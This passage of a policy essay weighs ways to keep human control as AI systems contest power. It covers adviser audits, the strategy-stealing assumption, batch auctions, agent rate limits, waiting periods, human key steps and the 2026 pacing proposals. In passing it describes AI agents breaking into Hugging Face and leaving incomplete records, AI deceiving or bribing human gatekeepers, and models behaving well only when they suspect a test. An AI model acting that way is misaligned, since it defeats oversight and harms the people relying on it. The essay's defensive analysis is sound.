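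Rival systems might check one another better, unless they had already agreed to share the gains from deceiving people.

Audits after the event are most useful for small, recurring decisions. If an adviser recommends accepting 200 minor trades a year, officials can examine 20 at random and drop the adviser if it has served them badly. An audit can't recover a power station that officials signed over on the adviser's recommendation. It also depends on honest records, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not always leave. AI can help with the auditing, but not yet reliably. When Wang and Saxena had an AI model rate the 15 trading designs, the model disagreed with their ratings on 53 percent of judgments.

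### The strategy-stealing assumption

An optimistic view of AI advisers comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). Christiano's assumption is that whatever an untrustworthy AI could do to gain influence, people with trustworthy AI and similar resources could do too. The influence they gained would be flexible, so they could decide later how to use it. The assumption's name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could copy it.

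Suppose people hold 99 percent of the world's resources and an untrustworthy AI holds 1 percent. People could in principle act as 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and each copying its strategy, and on average they would keep 99 percent. Speed would not put them at a disadvantage, because their own AI would act as quickly as the untrustworthy one.

The same reasoning is less encouraging for people who have already lost most of their influence. If they hold 5 percent of all influence and copy what everyone else does, they can expect to keep about 5 percent. To regain more, they would have to use some opportunity better than their rivals do, and copying gives them no particular reason to expect that.

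Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that people may not manage to build trustworthy AI as capable as the untrustworthy kind. People are also physically fragile, so an AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no equivalent threat against a system that can survive as copies in many places. In the discussion below his essay, he also granted that untrustworthy AI might gain a one-time advantage if it cared more about the long-term future than people did.

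Wei Dai, another participant in that discussion, objected that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, so an adviser that defers to its users' mistakes will lose to a system that has no such users. Christiano replied that users don't have to choose the strategy, because they can ask an AI to gain resources for them, keep them in control of those resources, and judge which resources matter.

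According to this reply, most of the delegation trap is real, but people do not lose control in any way that matters. On Christiano's view, a minister who let an adviser negotiate for the freight network would still be in control if she could decide afterwards how to run it. That standard is reasonable if the adviser is trustworthy, but otherwise she may learn only after the negotiation that the controls do not respond to her. The assumption concerns what people could achieve with trustworthy AI, so they can't use it to tell whether a particular adviser is trustworthy.

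### Which part to delegate

Noticing events is the safest task to delegate to an AI adviser, because a false alarm takes up an hour of an official's time and a true one comes with evidence she can inspect. The danger is that the start of a contest is missed or hidden. Officials should also keep simpler sensors and human observers, and never treat the lack of a warning as proof that nothing has happened.

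An AI adviser can also help officials make decisions if its advice is easy to check. Letting it choose which options officials see is riskier, because the experiments on nuclear choices suggest that people are influenced by the options they are shown. Officials could write some of the options themselves, always including waiting, and let the adviser decide alone only when a mistake would be minor and reversible.

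Acting on decisions is probably the most dangerous part to hand over. An AI that can throw the switches at every depot already has the control the ministry is trying to recover. Ordinary software or engineers can carry out most decisions instead, within limits the adviser cannot change. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, automatic halts and fixed loss limits outside the AI models prevented the crash that the fake headline had caused without them.

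In the freight example, the ministry took twelve days to respond, including four to learn of the offer. An AI adviser that reported the offer within an hour would cut the response to about eight days, in time for a ten-day offer, and people would still make the whole decision. If ministers had also authorized their officials to accept such offers after a one-day check, the response would take about four days. In the invented exponential pattern, the chance of at least one usable opening in a year is 0.2 percent with a twelve-day response, about 12 percent with an eight-day response and nearly 100 percent with a four-day response.

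Letting the adviser make the final check as well would save at most one more day, because the engineers would still need three days to reach the control rooms. Delegating the decision helps much more when the action takes only seconds, as in a cyber attack, but people would then have the least time to discover that the adviser was wrong.

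## Slowing the contest so that openings last longer

Slowing the contest is the last remaining answer to premise 4. Unlike an AI adviser, which shortens the time people need to respond, it would give them more time, and they could then make every decision themselves.

How much slowing would help depends on which of the invented patterns is closer to the truth. Suppose a rule made every move in the contest take ten times as long. Openings would last ten times as long, but only a tenth as many would appear each year. In the exponential pattern, an institution that needs a week to respond would go from a 28 percent chance of a usable opening in a year to near certainty. In the heavy-tailed pattern, its chance would stay at 89 percent, because each opening would be ten times as likely to outlast the week, which would offset the drop in their number. But the contest would also last longer, giving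 people more years to find a usable opening.

### Frequent batch auctions

The most fully developed proposal for slowing a contest between machines comes from share trading. Budish, Cramton and Shim want exchanges to end the race for stale quotes by holding *frequent batch auctions*, perhaps once a second or ten times a second, instead of handling messages one at a time.

1. During each interval, traders send in sealed offers to buy or sell, and can change or withdraw them.
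2. When the interval ends, the exchange finds the single price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer.
3. Buyers who bid at least that price, and sellers who asked for no more than it, all trade at that price.
4. The exchange publishes the result and the next interval begins.

Suppose a market maker offers shares at $100 and news makes them worth $100.10. In continuous trading, a firm whose order arrives before the market maker updates its price can buy them at $100. In a one-second auction, the market maker usually has time to raise its price. If it doesn't, competing firms bid the price up to nearly $100.10, and the fastest firm gains almost nothing.

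Speed matters only for news that arrives just before an auction. A firm that is 3 milliseconds faster than its rivals can use its lead on 0.3 percent of price jumps if auctions are a second apart, and on 3 percent if they are a tenth of a second apart. Programs would also have a fixed period to process prices, so firms would have less reason to sacrifice reliability for speed.

In Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, the argument is that ordinary investors pay for the speed race. Market makers lose money on stale quotes and recover it by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. In his model, the gap settles where

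investor trades × half the gap = price jumps × (size of jump − half the gap).

If investors make 100 trades an hour and the price jumps by $1.10 ten times an hour, half the gap between the buying and selling prices is 10 cents. Investors pay $10 an hour, the same amount that trading firms make from stale quotes. Firms keep joining the race until its profits are gone, so they end up spending all $10 on speed.

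### What happened on real exchanges

Taiwan's stock exchange, by contrast, switched from batch matching to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. It had long matched orders in batches, most recently every five seconds. The exchange expected the change to make trading more efficient and wanted to give traders more information before they traded, according to Taipei Times (2020).

Studies of Taiwan's switch to continuous trading disagree about its effects. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that market makers lost substantially more to faster or better-informed traders, as Budish's theory predicts. Other trading costs fell, but not by enough to offset the increase. Trading volume rose, and they think this was probably because of latency arbitrage. Citadel Securities, a trading firm that profits from continuous markets, credits the switch with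 narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, more stable prices and more trading in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022). Both studies had to separate the effect of the switch from the pandemic's turmoil, which Citadel Securities tried to do by comparing Taiwan with Hong Kong.

The economist Ravi Jagannathan found that auctions held a minute apart would make share price crashes significantly less severe. He noted that frequent batch auctions "have not caught on" and called for carefully designed market experiments to find out why.

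The closest thing in use is a partial version, the periodic auctions that the exchange company Cboe has run in Europe since 2015 and won approval to run in the United States in 2021. Markets Media's *Cboe's Periodic Auctions for US Equities Trading Approved* explains that an American auction lasts 100 milliseconds, starts only when matching buy and sell orders exist, and runs alongside continuous trading. Fast firms can therefore still race for stale quotes in the continuous market. Markets Media's *Cboe US Periodic Auction to Combat Off Exchange Volumes* reports that the European auctions were also exempt from limits on trading in private venues, so part of their appeal may have been unrelated to speed.

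Cboe (2025) measured how prices moved in the second after each American trade between December 2024 and May 2025. On average, prices moved less against people who had traded in its auctions than against those who had used its ordinary displayed orders, by 1.6 hundredths of a percent, or $1.60 on a $10,000 trade. These are the exchange's own figures, and traders chose which orders to send to the auctions, so that choice may explain part of the difference.

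A one-second auction puts fast and slow computers on equal terms but still leaves out anyone who needs a meeting. For people to benefit, the interval has to be longer than their response time. If an event is equally likely at any point in the interval, the share of events they can respond to is

1 − response time / interval.

In the freight example, suppose the AI systems could make binding deals only on one fixed day every 30 days. If the ministry took its original twelve days to respond, it could answer 60 percent of offers before the next dealing day. At its best response time of about four days, it could answer 87 percent. With weekly dealing days, it could answer 43 percent at its best response time and none at its original one. The auction would still go to the highest bidder, so extra time would do little for people with nothing to offer.

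### Limits on AI agents

An exchange can impose an auction because every trade goes through its computers. AI systems could deal with each other directly, so people would need to control something else that the systems cannot do without.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to trade and negotiate at a scale and speed that people can't directly oversee. Users would probably want their agents to negotiate faster and faster to get the best deals, much as trading firms paid for faster cables. Tomašev and colleagues argue that limits must be set in advance, because people will often be unable to step in while this happens.

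The simplest way to slow the contest is to limit transaction rates. If each system could make only one binding offer an hour, talks that need a thousand exchanges would take about six weeks instead of a couple of minutes. But the systems could negotiate privately and submit only the final terms. An agent could also open a thousand accounts, so the limit would have to apply to the owner. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to tie accounts to real people, and laws that would ban dealing with unregistered agents.

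A waiting period delays an action that nobody can undo, such as a very large payment. Tomašev and colleagues propose that software monitor agents and place temporary holds on suspicious transactions, with people reviewing only the most complex, novel or serious cases. That gives reviewers time, but only for the cases the software flags. A fixed wait for every transfer above a certain size would avoid this problem but would delay many harmless transfers.

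Agents could also trade in a separate market with its own currency. A crash there would spread less easily to the human economy, and people could inspect transfers wherever agents converted their currency into ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless. How open the market becomes depends on everyone's combined choices, and any company that let its agents buy directly from outside suppliers would gain an advantage. They expect a large, open agent economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it.

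Some actions could require a person to turn a key or sign a form on site, which takes the same time however fast an AI system thinks. But a system might deceive or bribe that person, or send so many requests that the person approves them without checking. If staff can examine only 20 requests a day, the rule should be limited to the most important actions, so that staff receive about that many.

| Measure | Who enforces it | What a defector gains | Whether it binds a misaligned system |
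|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The platform that records deals | More deals before others can answer | Only on that platform |
| Waiting period | Whoever carries out the action | Surprise | Yes, unless it can act without them |
| Separate market | Whoever controls currency conversion | Cheaper and faster access to real goods | Until outsiders trade with it directly |
| Human step for weapons or large transfers | Staff who hold the key | A faster attack or seizure | Yes, unless it deceives, coerces or bypasses them |

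Enforcement gets harder as more independent parties are involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three settings. When one organization runs all the agents, it can impose any of these limits itself. When several organizations share an environment, none can control all of it, so they have to agree on rules. The open internet has no central authority, so any governance has to come from many separate bodies. Rival AI powers would most resemble the open internet. The framework also excludes cases in which people break rules they have agreed to, which a contest for power would probably produce.

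### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

People can still set limits for the companies that build AI, and several proposals in 2026 were meant to use that power while it lasts. In July, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for pacing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" argued that companies should improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to make the models safer.

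Amodei's reasoning about governments is close to premise 3. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

The September plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, AI companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would then negotiate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the second would need an American antitrust exemption so that competitors could talk. Amodei compared a limit on AI systems improving their successors to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and said such a limit was at the edge of what is possible.

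On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, and Anthropic took small steps on its own. It put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). More than 100 staff moved to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic also barred any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

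Such a wait matters more as AI development speeds up. As an invented example, suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new model, and AI researchers eventually cut this to 10. A 14-day wait would lengthen the 120-day cycle by about 12 percent but more than double the 10-day one. With 10-day cycles, the company could produce 36 generations a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait and five with a 60-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, since older models could keep working on the next one during the wait.

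The wait also has to be long enough for people to learn something. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a 14-day wait would have been long enough for that. Independent investigators published their findings 44 days after the attack ended, which only the longer wait that Amodei wants from Congress would have covered. Even 90 days might not expose a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

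Someone also has to check that companies comply. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI proposed tracking pace by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity measures progress in the first stage of training, so a company could still speed up later stages. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

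### The case against slowing

Some critics think the danger is exaggerated. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told his followers that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. If he is right, slowing the contest would delay useful products for little benefit.

Others suspect self-interest. In June, when Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, the blogger manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, pointed out that a pause would be convenient for a company taking in billions of dollars. In the autumn Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed actions by Anthropic, including $500 billion in deals for computing capacity and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied with his own list, including the decision to delay the Mythos model, as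 thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. These lists don't show whether a legal limit on everyone would work, but a company that both races to develop AI and asks for limits will find it harder to persuade its rivals.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to giving the regulator so much power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, summarizes his argument that Amodei's plan discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who could stop it. He also expects established companies to write the rules in their own favour. His objection is strongest against a power to stop any model at any time. A fixed wait that ends automatically gives officials much less discretion, though Amodei's version would let an agency extend it.

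Competition may be the hardest obstacle to slowing down. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In the invented example, a company that ignored a 60-day wait could finish seven generations while a rival that followed it finished one. If only careful companies obeyed the rule, the least careful ones would gain an advantage.

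Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states such as China might build powerful AI first. Thezvi thinks America's lead is large enough to weaken this objection, and that there are other ways to manage the risk. If Amodei is right that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, gaining an extra year or two would require China's agreement or much tighter controls on its access to chips.

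### Limits that must exist before a contest

A limit on AI companies works through the people who still own the systems, so it has to take effect before independent AI powers start to compete. A misaligned system running on computers that nobody else controls can ignore a waiting period written into law. Slowing development could still help later, if it gave people time to build other kinds of limits.

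Steps that require a person, for weapons, power stations and large transfers, also have to be built in beforehand, with physical locks where possible. A system that already controls the switches has no reason to let anyone add these safeguards. Agents and their owners should also be registered early, since identifying the owners of millions of agents during a crisis would take longer than most openings last. Critical services are easiest to keep separate from agent markets before hospitals and power companies come to depend on those markets.

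People could introduce rate limits or batch auctions later on any platform they still run. The AI systems might want some limits too. Two evenly matched rivals that each feared a sudden attack could agree on a delay before either moves its forces, and people would benefit even though neither system intended it. But the agreement would last only while both feared a surprise attack, so a system that pulled far ahead would drop it.

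In the freight example, the ministry would have to fit its depots with switches that only a person on site can move, and do so while it still ran the network.
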